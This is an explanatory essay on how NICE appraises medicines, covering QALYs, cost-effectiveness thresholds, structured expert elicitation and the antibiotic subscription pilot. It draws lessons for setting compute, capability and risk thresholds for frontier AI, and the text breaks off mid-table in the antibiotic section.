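# What health technology assessment can teach those who set AI capability thresholds

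## Health technology assessment, AI thresholds and the judgement both need

Health technology assessment (HTA) is the formal evaluation of whether a medicine, device or test is worth providing or paying for. In England this is done by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which the British government set up in 1999 to advise the National Health Service (NHS). A medicines regulator decides whether a drug is safe and effective enough to go on sale, while NICE considers whether the NHS should buy it, given that the budget is fixed and the same money could treat other patients. The NHS normally has three months to make funding available for a drug that NICE recommends. NICE reports that it recommends around 70 medicines a year, 91% of those it evaluates.

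Many of these decisions come early in a drug's life, when a trial may have followed patients for two years but the committee needs to know what the drug does over twenty. NICE's committees therefore have to extrapolate, using a mixture of trial data, modelling and expert judgement. Over 25 years, NICE has written much about how to handle that mixture, who may contribute to it and how people can complain.

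The companies that build frontier AI systems (the most capable general-purpose models) and the governments that regulate them also set thresholds under uncertainty. A threshold may be an amount of computation used in training, or a degree of help that a model can give to someone planning a cyberattack, and crossing it brings legal duties or extra safeguards. The evidence about whether a model has crossed a threshold is often limited, and the rules for judging that evidence are fewer and newer than NICE's.

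### How NICE appraises a medicine

NICE (2022) sets out its process in a manual of nearly 200 pages, last updated in March 2026. For a new medicine, the company that makes it first submits a systematic review of the clinical and cost evidence and an economic model. Its medical director signs a statement that the company has disclosed all relevant trial data. An external assessment group, which is an independent academic team, then critically reviews the submission and can amend the model and rerun it on different assumptions. The company may check the group's report for factual errors.

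Both documents go to a standing committee whose members come from the NHS, universities, life sciences companies and the general public. NICE recruits them by open advertisement, initially for three years. Clinical experts and patient experts, most of them nominated by professional and patient organisations, give written evidence. They and two company representatives can answer questions at the meeting. The public can usually watch. Everyone except the committee and NICE's staff then leaves, and the committee agrees its recommendation, normally by consensus. The staff play no part in the decision, and neither do the company and the experts, who know the drug best.

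The committee can recommend a drug for everyone its licence covers, recommend it for a narrower group, restrict it to research, or reject it. It can also recommend managed access, in which the NHS funds the drug temporarily while the company collects specified evidence for a new appraisal. If the draft recommendation is negative or restrictive, NICE normally holds a 28-day consultation, in which members of the public can comment as well as the organisations involved. The committee then usually meets again to consider the comments. The company, patient groups, professional bodies and other formal consultees can appeal against the final draft. When NICE publishes the guidance, it also publishes the evidence submissions, the external group's report, and the consultation comments with its replies, except for confidential material.

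### QALYs, ICERs and the health lost elsewhere

NICE needs a common unit to compare a cancer drug with a hip replacement. It uses the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which equals one year of life in full health. Analysts multiply the time a patient spends in each state of health by a score for that state, where full health is 1 and death is 0. Four years at a score of 0.5 make two QALYs. Patients describe their own health on a standard questionnaire, the EQ-5D, and analysts convert the answers into scores using values supplied by a sample of the public.

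By August 2026 NICE had adopted a new set of these values. In *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, a post for the drug industry's trade association, Lamb (2026) warned that the switch could restrict access to some medicines, particularly those that improve quality of life without extending survival.

The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) is the extra cost of a treatment divided by the extra QALYs it brings. Take a drug that costs £15,000 more than current care and adds half a QALY:

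ICER = £15,000 ÷ 0.5 = £30,000 per QALY

Whether that is good value depends on what else the £15,000 could do. The cost-effectiveness threshold, the cost per QALY above which NICE normally does not recommend a treatment, stands in for the answer. In principle it is the price at which the NHS produces a QALY in the services that a new drug displaces. That gives a second formula, for the drug's net effect on the health of all patients together:

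Net health effect = extra QALYs − (extra cost ÷ threshold)

At a threshold of £20,000, the £15,000 would have bought 0.75 QALYs for other patients. The drug adds only 0.5, so the net loss is 0.25 QALYs. At a threshold of £30,000, the drug displaces as many QALYs as it adds. NICE's range ran from £20,000 to £30,000 until 2026, when it rose to £25,000 to £35,000, according to NICE's announcement. The same drug now produces a net loss of 0.1 QALYs at the bottom of the range and a net gain of about 0.07 at the top.

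NICE uses a range because it does not know the true figure. It acknowledges in its manual that it lacks complete information on the costs and benefits of everything the NHS might give up. If a drug's ICER is below the range, the committee normally bases its decision on the cost-effectiveness estimate. Within the range, it must also refer explicitly to other matters, such as how certain the ICER is and whether the QALY has missed some benefit. Above the range, the higher the ICER, the stronger the case for the drug must be.

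### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

AI policy has three kinds of threshold, while NICE has one. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps, and the European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

A capability threshold describes an ability that triggers safeguards once a model has it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Companies include these thresholds in their frontier safety frameworks, the published policies that set out what happens when a model reaches one.

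A risk threshold sets the probability and size of harm that count as too high. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats training compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities, and those capabilities as a proxy for the harm it may cause. Developers can measure compute easily and forecast it early, but it is the least direct indicator of harm. A small, cleverly trained model may be dangerous and a huge one harmless, so the paper proposes using compute only as a first filter. Capabilities are a more direct indicator, and developers can test for them, but the danger from a given capability also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well prepared society is.

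Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds are the most principled of the three because they refer directly to what people care about. A company could set the same limit on expected deaths from cyberattacks and from biological weapons, and so allocate its safety effort consistently. It would also have to say how much risk is too much before seeing the results for its own model, when it would be less tempted to call them acceptable.

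Someone has to estimate the risk, which is difficult because there are few past incidents to learn from and researchers understand poorly why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. A firm also has a reason to produce a low estimate if its release date depends on the result. Even with a perfect estimate, someone would still have to decide how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which existing limits on the probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million per year to one in a hundred billion per year, depending on the industry and the country.

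They propose a compromise in which a company first states its risk thresholds. It then builds a risk model, which traces the steps from an ability of the AI system to actual harm. For a biological attack, the steps might be forming the plan, acquiring the agent, growing it and releasing it. The company would set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the estimated risk exceeds a risk threshold. Day-to-day decisions would rest mainly on capability tests. While risk estimates remain unreliable, the authors want them to inform decisions but not determine them. They also think regulators should ultimately define the risk thresholds, because regulators have more legitimacy than companies.

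This seems sensible, but it only moves the hard estimate to an earlier stage. Somebody must still judge how much a given ability raises the chance of a catastrophe, and no later test will reveal a mistake in that judgement.

NICE's threshold most resembles a risk threshold. It is expressed in terms of health itself, and each new drug needs its own estimate. NICE can manage this because it usually has trials in which patients took the drug, whereas nobody can run a trial of an AI catastrophe. Both fields face the problem of convenient estimates. The company that submits a drug's ICER has an interest in the result, and the external assessment group exists largely to look for flaws in the estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, in which outside assessors and regulators check the companies' figures.

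### Where the line lies, whether a product has crossed it, and what follows

Suppose three members of a committee disagree about the £15,000 drug. The first thinks £30,000 is too much to pay for a QALY, which is a view about where the threshold should be. The second would pay £30,000 but believes that the trial overstated the drug's benefit and that the real gain is 0.3 QALYs. The ICER is then £50,000, and the dispute is over whether this drug has crossed the threshold. The third shares that doubt but would fund the drug for a few years while the company gathers better data, which is a view about what should follow.

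A larger trial could settle the argument about the 0.3 QALYs. It could not tell anyone what a QALY is worth.

NICE keeps the three matters partly separate. The government decided to raise the range in 2026. Estimating the ICER is a distinct stage called assessment. In the next stage, appraisal, the committee weighs the estimate against other considerations and chooses a recommendation. Charlton (2019), in *NICE and Fair?*, a study of how the agency's policies changed over two decades, describes the separation of assessment from appraisal as the backbone of the process. But the separation is incomplete, because the manual says a committee that doubts an ICER should be more cautious about a drug whose ICER lies inside the range. Uncertainty about the drug can therefore in effect change the threshold it has to meet. Readers of the guidance may struggle to tell whether the committee distrusted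 the evidence or thought the benefit too expensive.

Setting a threshold, testing against it and deciding what to do next are harder to separate in AI, because under a voluntary framework one company can do all three. A capability threshold is also usually defined as the level of ability at which extra safeguards become necessary, so an argument about the safeguards easily turns into an argument about the level. Koessler and colleagues allow that a company might learn that one of its capability thresholds lets through too much risk and still leave it in place, either because the ability brings large benefits or because the company has good reason to distrust the risk estimate. The first reason concerns where the threshold should be, while the second concerns the facts. An outsider who sees only that the threshold has stayed the same cannot know which reason the company acted on. In 2025 the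 Frontier Model Forum listed how to decide when a model has crossed a threshold among the field's open questions.

### Fair process when people disagree about principles

Evidence alone will not determine where to set a threshold, and agreement on principles is hard to reach. Daniels (2000) recalls in *Accountability for reasonableness* that some countries first appointed national commissions to write principles for rationing health care, and that critics found the results too general and unclear to use. Reasonable people disagree about how much priority the worst-off patients should get, and about whether many small benefits can outweigh one large one. Daniels proposes seeking agreement on a fair procedure, so that someone who loses can still accept the decision as legitimate.

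Daniels and Sabin (2008), in their update to *Accountability for reasonableness*, set four conditions for the procedure. First, decision-makers must make the grounds for their decision public. Second, those grounds must be reasons that stakeholders can agree are relevant. Third, the decision must be open to revision in the light of new evidence and arguments, and Daniels also wants the people affected to be able to appeal. Fourth, some form of enforcement must ensure that the other three conditions are met. *The four conditions of 'accountability for reasonableness'*, a table from a study of Ontario hospitals, describes this enforcement as either voluntary or public regulation, which matters for AI because much of its regulation is voluntary.

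NICE's experience shows a weakness in the framework it adopted, which requires relevant reasons without specifying what makes a reason relevant. Charlton explains that NICE filled this gap with a second set of principles based on opportunity cost, the health that other patients lose when the NHS pays for something new. Charlton read 32 of the agency's policy documents from 1999 to 2018 and interviewed eight people close to its work. The first manual had eight pages of substance, and by the end of the period NICE had two manuals totalling 139 pages. Some of the added detail settled questions that committees had been free to discuss. In 1999 they could consider a treatment's effect on economic productivity, but later editions ruled this out. Charlton concludes that the changes weakened NICE's commitment to public and relevant reasons. Detailed written rules make decisions more consistent, but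 they can also hide a value judgement in a technical method, where few people will think to challenge it. A long protocol for testing AI models could hide value judgements in the same way.

Another difficulty in applying the framework to AI is identifying the stakeholders. Daniels and Sabin had in mind a health system sharing out its resources among the people it covers, where the stakeholders are fairly clear. The victims of a misused AI model, however, could live anywhere and may never have dealt with its developer. The four conditions still suggest what to look for in the cases that follow, five from health care and three from AI: who supplies the evidence, who judges it, what the deciding body publishes, who may object, and what reopens the decision.

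## How NICE accepts expert judgement as evidence

*Technical Support Document 26* (Oakley, Ren and colleagues, 2025), advice that NICE funded but has not adopted as policy, points out that statistical models which look almost identical during a trial can diverge widely afterwards. This makes them less useful when a committee has to extrapolate beyond the end of the trial, so companies ask doctors for their judgement. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024), a task force report for the health economics society ISPOR, cites a review of 25 company submissions to NICE from 2018 and 2019. Experts had supplied a total of 173 figures for 23 of them, but only four submissions gave specific detail on the method, such as the questionnaire.

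### What the manual allows

NICE deals with expert judgement in three paragraphs of its manual. Under paragraph 3.3.21, a company can use expert elicitation as evidence when there are no data from trials, non-randomised studies or registries, or when the committee considers it appropriate in view of all the other evidence. The second condition is broad, but the committee, not the company, decides whether it is met. NICE still strongly prefers randomised trials for estimating the effect of one treatment compared with another.

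NICE accepts expert judgement gathered by structured or unstructured methods, but warns that both carry a risk of bias and high uncertainty. It prefers structured expert elicitation, a set procedure for turning experts' beliefs about an unknown quantity into probability distributions, because the procedure is designed to reduce bias and gives some indication of how unsure the experts are. NICE says companies should follow an existing protocol, such as the Medical Research Council's.

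Oakley and colleagues describe unstructured elicitation. A company shows a doctor several projected survival curves and asks which look plausible, or asks for a single figure, such as the percentage of patients alive after ten years. A doctor who answers "10%" might find 20% astonishing or quite possible, and the committee cannot tell which.

Paragraph 3.3.22 covers expert opinion, which experts give without a formal elicitation procedure. Clinical and patient experts can offer opinions in words or numbers, and the committee can use these opinions to supplement, support or refute observed data. For example, a surgeon who tells the committee that about 5% of patients will have complications is giving an opinion. It would be elicitation if the surgeon were first trained in probability and then stated a range for the complication rate under a written protocol. The paragraph does not specify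 how strong an opinion must be before it can refute a trial.

Paragraph 3.3.23 requires the company to report clearly how it planned and ran the exercise, including how it found and selected the experts, and how far they agreed or how it combined their answers. The rule covers numerical opinion as well as elicitation, so it still applies if the company calls the exercise a consultation.

### The reference case

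NICE compares treatments for very different diseases, and those comparisons would mean little if every company chose its own methods. The reference case is the standard set of methods that every analysis submitted to an agency must include, though analysts may depart from them if they justify it. NICE's version counts costs to the NHS and publicly funded social care. It includes health effects on carers where relevant. Analysts express health effects in QALYs, preferably measured with the EQ-5D questionnaire in adults, and give each extra QALY the same weight whoever receives it, except in specific circumstances. The analysis must cover a long enough period to capture all important differences between the treatments.

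NICE discounts future costs and health effects at 3.5% a year. This matters a good deal for long extrapolations, because a QALY gained in twenty years counts as 1 ÷ 1.035^20, or about half, of a QALY gained today.

A company may think that one of these methods does not suit its product. A maker of hearing implants, for instance, might object that the EQ-5D has no question about hearing. The company can submit a second analysis that uses another questionnaire, but it must justify the change, keep the two analyses separate and estimate how much the change affects the result. The committee then discusses how much weight to give the second analysis. These arguments can become heated, and one was part of the Alzheimer's drug appeals of 2026.

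The arrangement makes it harder for a company to pick whichever method makes its product look best, because the standard result always appears alongside the one the company prefers. It also lets NICE consider unusual cases.

### The Medical Research Council protocol, step by step

Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021), in *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, applied the same idea to elicitation itself. Their project had funding from the Medical Research Council (MRC), a British public funder of medical research. They began by reviewing 16 existing guidelines, none of them written for health care decisions. The guidelines agreed entirely on six points:

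- Break complicated quantities down into simpler ones that people can observe.
- Use between 5 and 10 experts.
- Make the experts' roles explicit.
- Pilot the exercise.
- Ask the experts for their reasons.
- Combine the answers after the elicitation.

The guidelines disagreed at least partly on most other choices. The team therefore wrote nine principles and judged the remaining options against them. An exercise should be transparent, useful for the decision at hand, and as consistent with other exercises as time and money allow. It should capture each expert's own uncertainty, counter known biases, and suit people who know medicine better than statistics. Its designers should notice when experts have to stretch their knowledge to unfamiliar cases, explore disagreements between experts, and encourage everyone to perform well. About 30 people from public agencies, industry and research attended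 a workshop on the draft, and all agreed that the list of principles was complete.

The resulting protocol starts with the choice of experts. There should be at least five, who know the subject and hold a range of defensible views. The organisers record and minimise conflicts of interest, and they include people who did not help to design the exercise. The experts do not need to be statisticians, because training can cover the probability they need.

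Oakley and colleagues would tentatively accept three experts, but say nobody can rigorously justify an exact number. Adding experts to a panel may not bring researchers closer to the true survival rate, as adding patients to a trial does, because the experts may all have read the same papers. Oakley and colleagues also warn companies against relying on doctors they already work with or inviting only the most senior ones.

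Organisers next choose which quantities to ask about. Health economists' models often contain odds ratios or regression coefficients, which few doctors think about. Organisers should instead ask for something a doctor could count, such as how many patients out of 100 will be alive after a year, and derive the model's figures from the answers. *Developing a reference protocol for structured expert elicitation in health-care decision-making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021), the full report of the project, adds that related answers must be consistent. An expert asked separately about survival at two years and at five could give answers that imply more patients are alive at the later date. It is safer to ask how many of those alive at two years will reach five.

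The organisers then try out the questions on a few people and train the experts with practice questions and an explanation of common biases. One is anchoring, in which people adjust too little from an initial number, so the organisers ask for the lowest and highest plausible values before a central one. Experts may also confuse variation between patients with uncertainty about the average. A doctor may know that 30% of patients recover but still give a wide range because no one can predict which ones will.

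Each expert answers alone, preferably face to face with a facilitator. Two formats are common. In the "chips and bins" method, the expert distributes a fixed number of chips over ranges of values, placing more on the likelier ranges. In the quartile method, the expert names values that divide the possibilities into four equally likely parts. The MRC protocol permits either. Oakley and colleagues prefer to start with quartiles for survival estimates, because an expert may put all the chips in one bin if the bins are badly chosen.

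After answering, the experts see their distributions and can revise them, and they may also talk to one another. Bojke and colleagues collect individual answers first because a group seeking consensus can lose real differences of view, and because busy clinicians are hard to bring together.

Experts also record how they reached their answers. Two doctors may give different figures because one works at a specialist centre and sees sicker patients, and the committee would want to know that.

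Finally, an analyst fits a probability distribution to each expert's answers and combines the distributions by linear pooling, which means taking their weighted average. The protocol weights every expert equally. Analysts may adjust answers that contradict one another, but not simply to make the experts agree. They can depart from the standard methods if they justify the change and test how much it affects the results, as in NICE's reference case.

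### A worked example with three experts

Oakley and colleagues give three experts' hypothetical estimates of the proportion of patients who will still be alive at a future date, such as ten years after treatment.

| Expert | Lowest plausible | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Highest plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 8% | 10% | 12% | 20% |
| B | 8% | 10% | 11% | 12% | 15% |
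| C | 7% | 10% | 12% | 20% | 30% |

Expert A puts a probability of 0.25 on each of four ranges: 0–8%, 8–10%, 10–12% and 12–20%. To check the answers, the facilitator can ask A to imagine betting on which range contains the true figure, and A should have no clear preference.

The simplest way to turn these answers into a distribution is to spread each 0.25 evenly across its range. Suppose the drug is good value only if more than 15% of patients survive. For A, the top range is eight percentage points wide and five of those points lie above 15%. B considers anything above 15% implausible. C puts 0.25 on values above 20%, plus a share of the range from 12% to 20%. The probabilities that survival exceeds 15% are therefore:

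A: 0.25 × 5/8 = 0.16

B: 0

C: 0.25 + (0.25 × 5/8) = 0.41

Linear pooling with equal weights gives (0.16 + 0 + 0.41) ÷ 3, or about 0.19. Repeating the calculation at other values gives a pooled median of 11%, with quartiles of roughly 9% and 14%.

If the company had asked only for best estimates, it would have heard 10%, 11% and 12% and might have reported near-unanimity. The full distributions show that C thinks the drug has a fair chance of doing much better, while B thinks this is very unlikely. Oakley and colleagues call a disagreement significant when one expert's quartile lies beyond another's plausible limit. C's upper quartile of 20% is above B's limit of 15%, so a facilitator would ask both to explain their reasoning.

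In practice, analysts usually want a smooth curve. For a proportion, they often use a beta distribution, which takes only values between 0 and 1. They choose its parameters, written θ, to minimise the squared gaps between the curve and the expert's answers:

R(θ) = Σ (pᵢ − F(xᵢ; θ))²

Here xᵢ is a value the expert named, pᵢ is the expert's probability that the truth lies at or below it, and F(xᵢ; θ) is the probability according to the curve.

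The fitted curve can also help check for overconfidence, because a beta distribution corresponds to a certain number of observed patients. If an expert's median estimate of the survival rate is 5%, and the expert is 99% sure that the true rate lies between 3% and 7%, the matching curve is equivalent to having observed 948 patients, of whom 48 survived. If the expert has treated 60, the range is probably too narrow. Oakley and colleagues advise caution with this comparison, since doctors also know things they did not learn by counting patients.

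### Four other protocols

Soares and colleagues compare the MRC protocol with four others. The protocols differ mainly in how much the experts talk to one another and how their answers are combined into one distribution.

| Protocol | Contact between experts | How the answers become one distribution | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRC | None needed; discussion may follow | Average with equal weights | Face-to-face sessions are hard to arrange where experts are few |
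| Sheffield (SHELF) | Facilitated discussion after individual answers | The group agrees on one | The result may look too certain |
| Cooke's classical method | None needed | Average weighted by test performance | Good test questions are hard to find |
| IDEA | Feedback and discussion between two individual rounds | Average, with equal or performance weights | Little guidance on fitting distributions |
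| Modified Delphi | Anonymous summaries between rounds | Average after a fixed number of rounds | Experts cannot talk through a complex question |

In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, the facilitator asks the experts what a rational and impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion, so they can reach agreement without changing their own minds. If A, B and C still disagreed, the observer's distribution should be wide. Soares and colleagues worry that pressure to agree can still make the distribution too narrow, and they stress the need for an experienced facilitator.

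In IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts also discuss their first answers with a facilitator, but each then gives a second answer alone. The European Food Safety Authority's modified Delphi method replaces the discussion with anonymous summaries, so that a forceful or eminent expert has less influence.

In Cooke's classical method, the organisers test the experts on questions whose answers are already known to the organisers, and give more weight to those whose ranges tend to contain the truth without being uselessly wide. The first of these qualities is calibration, the match between the probabilities someone states and how often the events happen. For example, one team that wanted forecasts of antibiotic resistance tested its experts on ten resistance rates from earlier years.

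The weights can change the result a great deal. In the example above, the pooled probability that survival exceeds 15% was 0.19. If B did well enough on the test to earn half the total weight, with a quarter each for A and C, the pooled probability would fall to 0.14. If C earned half instead, it would rise to 0.24.

One objection to weighting experts by performance is that an expert with a financial interest in the drug may know the field well, score highly and so gain more influence over the answer. Bojke and colleagues also find it unclear where the test scores would come from in health technology assessment. For survival estimates, Oakley and colleagues suggest taking published trials, hiding the later part of each survival curve and asking the experts to continue it. This should work for cancers with many past trials, but it would be less useful for a wholly new kind of treatment or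 for formal estimates of AI risk, where the events in question may never have happened.

Soares and colleagues suggest the MRC protocol when time is short, and the Sheffield framework or a consensus version of the MRC protocol when very little is known. They advise against seeking consensus when the purpose is to decide whether to fund more research, because the funder needs to know about any disagreement. The task force based these suggestions on practical considerations and found little to no empirical evidence for choosing one method over another. Three of its eleven authors had helped write the MRC protocol.

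### What three experiments found

Elicitation methods are difficult to test because nobody can directly observe what an expert believes. If a doctor's distribution turns out to be wrong, the doctor may have had mistaken beliefs or may have expressed reasonable ones badly. Bojke and colleagues addressed this problem by running three experiments in which they controlled what people knew.

The researchers recruited 72 students at the University of York who had a health background or were in clinical training. Each student ran a simulated clinic on a computer, chose between two pills each day, and saw how many of that day's 6 to 13 patients got symptom relief. The student then estimated the proportion of all patients whom the better pill would help. Because the simulation was the only source of information, the researchers could calculate how certain the student should be.

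The first experiment compared chips and bins with the quartile method. Neither method biased the estimates up or down, but the students adjusted their certainty too little to the strength of the evidence. After 25 clinic days with fairly steady results, their distributions were typically almost four times as wide as the data justified. After ten days with erratic results, they were about half as wide as justified. The quartile method gave wider distributions than chips and bins when the evidence was strong. Chips and bins was preferred by 65% of the students.

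NICE prefers structured methods partly because they indicate how uncertain experts are, but the students did worst at expressing their uncertainty, even after training.

In the second experiment, the students saw two subgroups of patients in unequal numbers, such as 80 to 20, and had to estimate the result for a population split equally between them. Reweighting the subgroups did not make their answers noticeably less accurate. However, each student did this only once, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. Doctors who extrapolate from adults to children also face a much harder task than reweighting two groups.

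The third experiment tested how people respond to the views of others. The students saw a group estimate that the researchers had invented. When the group agreed with them, 20% changed their answers, compared with 54% when it disagreed and 61% when it disagreed and was more certain. In another version, the students saw three other people's separate estimates, and 53% changed their answers if the three agreed with one another, compared with 24% if they did not.

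This is sensible behaviour, but the students who changed their answers had initially been about as accurate as those who did not. If poor estimators are no more likely to move than good ones, it is not obvious how repeated rounds of feedback would improve the group's answer. The team took this as a reason to doubt the Delphi method and prefer individual elicitation. It seems a fairly weak reason, since nobody gave the students an argument. A doctor who learns that a colleague has seen late relapses has better grounds for changing an estimate than a student who sees another curve on a screen.

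Bojke and colleagues found too little evidence to make a firm recommendation on almost any choice of method. The case for their protocol therefore rests mostly on accountability. When a company uses a standard method and documents it, outsiders can see who the experts were, what they said and what the analyst did with their answers. This is useful even if nobody has shown that the method makes the answers more accurate.

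### How accurate the experts have been

Experts' estimates can be tested by comparing them with what later happened to the patients. In *Why TSD26 Matters*, a conference abstract from the consultancy Costello Medical, Beale, Freeman and Porteous did this for NICE appraisals of breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer drugs from 2020 to 2023. Expert opinion had informed the choice of survival curve in 44 of 49 appraisals. Only nine of them had both unredacted estimates and later trial results, which allowed 26 comparisons.

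In 13 of the 26 cases, the experts' estimates were within 5% of the later trial figure. In 12 of the other 13, they were too pessimistic. If experts underestimate how long patients live on a new drug, its ICER looks worse than it should, and NICE may reject a drug that is good value. If they underestimate survival on the existing treatment, the new drug's ICER looks better than it should, and NICE may accept a drug that is poor value. The abstract does not give separate results for new and existing treatments.

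So many of the errors run in the same direction that chance is an unlikely explanation, although the 26 comparisons come from only nine appraisals and are not independent. In all 44 appraisals, companies had gathered the opinions informally, through telephone conferences, advisory boards and, in one case, a survey. Beale and colleagues conclude that the results support structured elicitation. The results do show a problem with the informal approach, but the study had no structured exercise to compare it with, so we don't know whether one would have done better. If the doctors were all pessimistic for the same reason, such as long experience with older and weaker drugs, averaging their distributions would preserve the error.

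Even with perfect follow-up data, a single result is little help in judging an expert's probability distribution. Suppose 14% of patients turn out to be alive after ten years. Expert B, who gave a probability of 0.25 to the range from 12% to 15%, was neither right nor wrong. Judging B's calibration would take many such forecasts, and NICE's redactions make these hard to collect. Oakley and colleagues therefore judge an exercise largely by how it was run: whether the organisers gathered the relevant evidence, whether the experts understood the task and spent enough time on it, and whether anyone challenged their answers.

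Much of the existing work falls short of that standard. The systematic review *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes* found a considerable lack of technical detail at every stage, and concluded that current methods and reporting are "not fit for purpose". Committees cannot properly assess a figure without knowing how the company obtained it.

NICE's stated preference has had little effect on what companies submit. In *Structured Expert Elicitation for Long-Term Survival Estimates in NICE Appraisals*, Thurgar, Hopmans Galofre and colleagues examined appraisals NICE published between March 2025, when the new advice appeared, and May 2026. Long-term survival was a key issue in 47 of them. Companies used structured elicitation in four of those, one of which did not name a specific method. The external assessment groups and the committees rarely discussed the methods in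 detail, though one group objected to the small number of experts. In two other appraisals, the committee noted the lack of structured elicitation as a weakness.

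## Two antibiotics valued with little clinical evidence

A new antibiotic that works when others fail is most valuable if doctors rarely use it, because heavy use breeds resistant bacteria. Hospitals keep such drugs in reserve, so a company paid by the dose earns very little from them. According to NICE's *Cefiderocol for treating severe drug-resistant gram-negative bacterial infections* (2022), 41 new antimicrobials were in clinical trials in 2020, compared with about 1,800 cancer drugs that work through the immune system.

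In 2019, NICE, NHS England and the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) began testing another way to pay for antibiotics. NHS England would give a company a fixed annual sum, however much of its antibiotic hospitals used, and the sum would reflect the drug's benefit to the whole population's health. After an open competition, the project team chose two drugs in December 2020, Shionogi's cefiderocol and Pfizer's ceftazidime-avibactam. A special NICE committee met in public in January and February 2022, and the payments began that July.

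The committee had to estimate how much benefit the drugs would provide over twenty years, though hardly anyone had tested them in the kind of patients who would receive them.

### A payment that does not depend on sales

The contracts run for three years, and NHS England can extend them to ten. Hospitals still buy the drugs at a confidential price, but NHS England subtracts those purchases from its quarterly payments to the company. It capped each contract at £10 million a year. According to NICE, NHS England and DHSC's *Lessons learnt from the UK project to test new models*, which reports on workshops held in 2022, officials set the cap by scaling published estimates of what the whole world would have to pay to make a new antibiotic worth developing to England's share of the drug market, rather than by using QALYs.

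NICE normally starts with a drug's price and works out the ICER. Here the price was what everyone wanted to know, so the analysts set it to zero and added up all the other effects:

Population net health effect = patients treated × (QALYs gained per patient + NHS savings per patient ÷ £20,000)

The £20,000 was the bottom of NICE's range at the time. It also converts the payment itself into health:

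£1,000,000 ÷ £20,000 = 50 QALYs

So other patients lose 50 QALYs for each £1 million that the NHS spends on an antibiotic. If the antibiotic gives the population 50 QALYs, the NHS can pay at most £1 million for it without causing a net loss of health.

NICE commissioned the model from academics at York and Sheffield because there was no agreed way to model antibiotics. Shionogi did not submit an economic model of its own.

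### Trials in the wrong patients

The analysts focused on a few uses where they expected the drugs to help most. For cefiderocol, these were hospital-acquired pneumonia and complicated urinary tract infections, both caused by bacteria that make metallo-beta-lactamases. These enzymes break down carbapenems, a class of antibiotics hospitals have long relied on.

Cefiderocol had been tested in three randomised trials. Two included only patients whose infections carbapenems could still treat. The third enrolled patients with carbapenem-resistant infections, but only 23 of them had bacteria with the relevant enzymes, 16 on cefiderocol and 7 on other treatments. The observational studies had between 2 and 17 such patients each. The analysts could not just use the results of the larger trials, because an older antibiotic may match cefiderocol against ordinary bacteria and fail against resistant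 ones. Those trials would therefore overstate how well the older drug works against resistant infections.

Better trials would be hard to run, because few patients have these infections and it would probably be unethical to randomize those whose bacteria resist every drug except the new one.

The analysts turned to laboratory data. A laboratory grows bacteria from a patient's sample and adds increasing amounts of an antibiotic until the growth stops. If growth stops below a set concentration, called the breakpoint, the laboratory classes the bacteria as susceptible to the drug. In the full assessment report, *Cefiderocol for treating severe aerobic Gram-negative bacterial infections*, Woods, Schmitt and colleagues (2024) combined the available studies in a statistical model.

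The answer depended heavily on the breakpoint, which for cefiderocol is 2 milligrams per litre in Europe and 4 in the United States. Among Enterobacterales (a large group of bacteria that includes *E. coli*) with the enzymes, an estimated 67% of samples were susceptible by the European breakpoint and 87% by the American one. Cefiderocol looked worse than colistin (an old antibiotic that often damages the kidneys) by the European breakpoint and better by the American one. The 67% estimate was also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 22% to 95%.

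Susceptibility in a dish also doesn't reliably predict how a patient will respond, because the patient may have other serious illnesses or an infection in tissue that the drug barely reaches. Clinical advisers thought the laboratory result for meropenem, one of the comparison drugs, was so misleading that the analysts assumed the drug had no effect. The committee accepted susceptibility as a reasonable substitute for clinical outcomes, largely because there was nothing better.

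### What the experts estimated

To turn susceptibility into QALYs, the analysts needed to know how much more likely patients are to survive if they receive a drug that works against their bacteria in the laboratory. Two published studies provided evidence on patients who start treatment before the laboratory results arrive. The analysts found none on patients whose doctors already have the results, so they ran a single structured expert elicitation for both antibiotics.

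The expert elicitation followed the Medical Research Council protocol, using the chips and bins method and equally weighted linear pooling. The experts worked online and could revise their answers after seeing the group's.

The questions covered three infections: hospital-acquired pneumonia, pneumonia in patients on ventilators, and complicated urinary tract infection. For each one, the experts gave separate answers for patients who received an effective drug and patients who did not. They estimated:

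- the proportion of patients alive 30 days after treatment began
- the average length of stay in hospital
- the share of that stay spent in intensive care, in a high dependency unit and on a general ward.

The last question asked for single figures, without any measure of uncertainty. The briefing in *Supplementary file 2* told the experts to ignore side effects and assume that no patient suffered acute kidney injury, because the model dealt with those separately. It also listed four trials in related patients. In the three that covered pneumonia, between 8% and 33% of patients died within 28 days.

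Eleven experts agreed to take part and received training. Nine started the exercise and seven finished it. Of the nine, five were microbiologists and only one was an intensive care consultant, although according to the pooled answers, pneumonia patients spend at least half their stay in intensive care. Only two experts said they had looked at the group's results, and one of them changed an answer.

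Two experts gave answers implying that, for two of the infections, patients did worse on a drug that worked against their bacteria. The analysts judged this implausible and removed both experts from the main analysis. Woods and colleagues say this left five experts, about half the number they cite as advisable. NICE gives the number of experts as five to seven, depending on the question, perhaps because it counted people who had stopped partway.

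| Infection | Alive at 30 days, effective drug | Alive at 30 days, no effective drug | Difference (percentage points) | Difference with all experts included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital-acquired pneumonia | 64.2% | 43.6% | 20.6 | 9.2 |
| Pneumonia on a ventilator | 55.3% | 35.2% | 20.1 | 13.8 |
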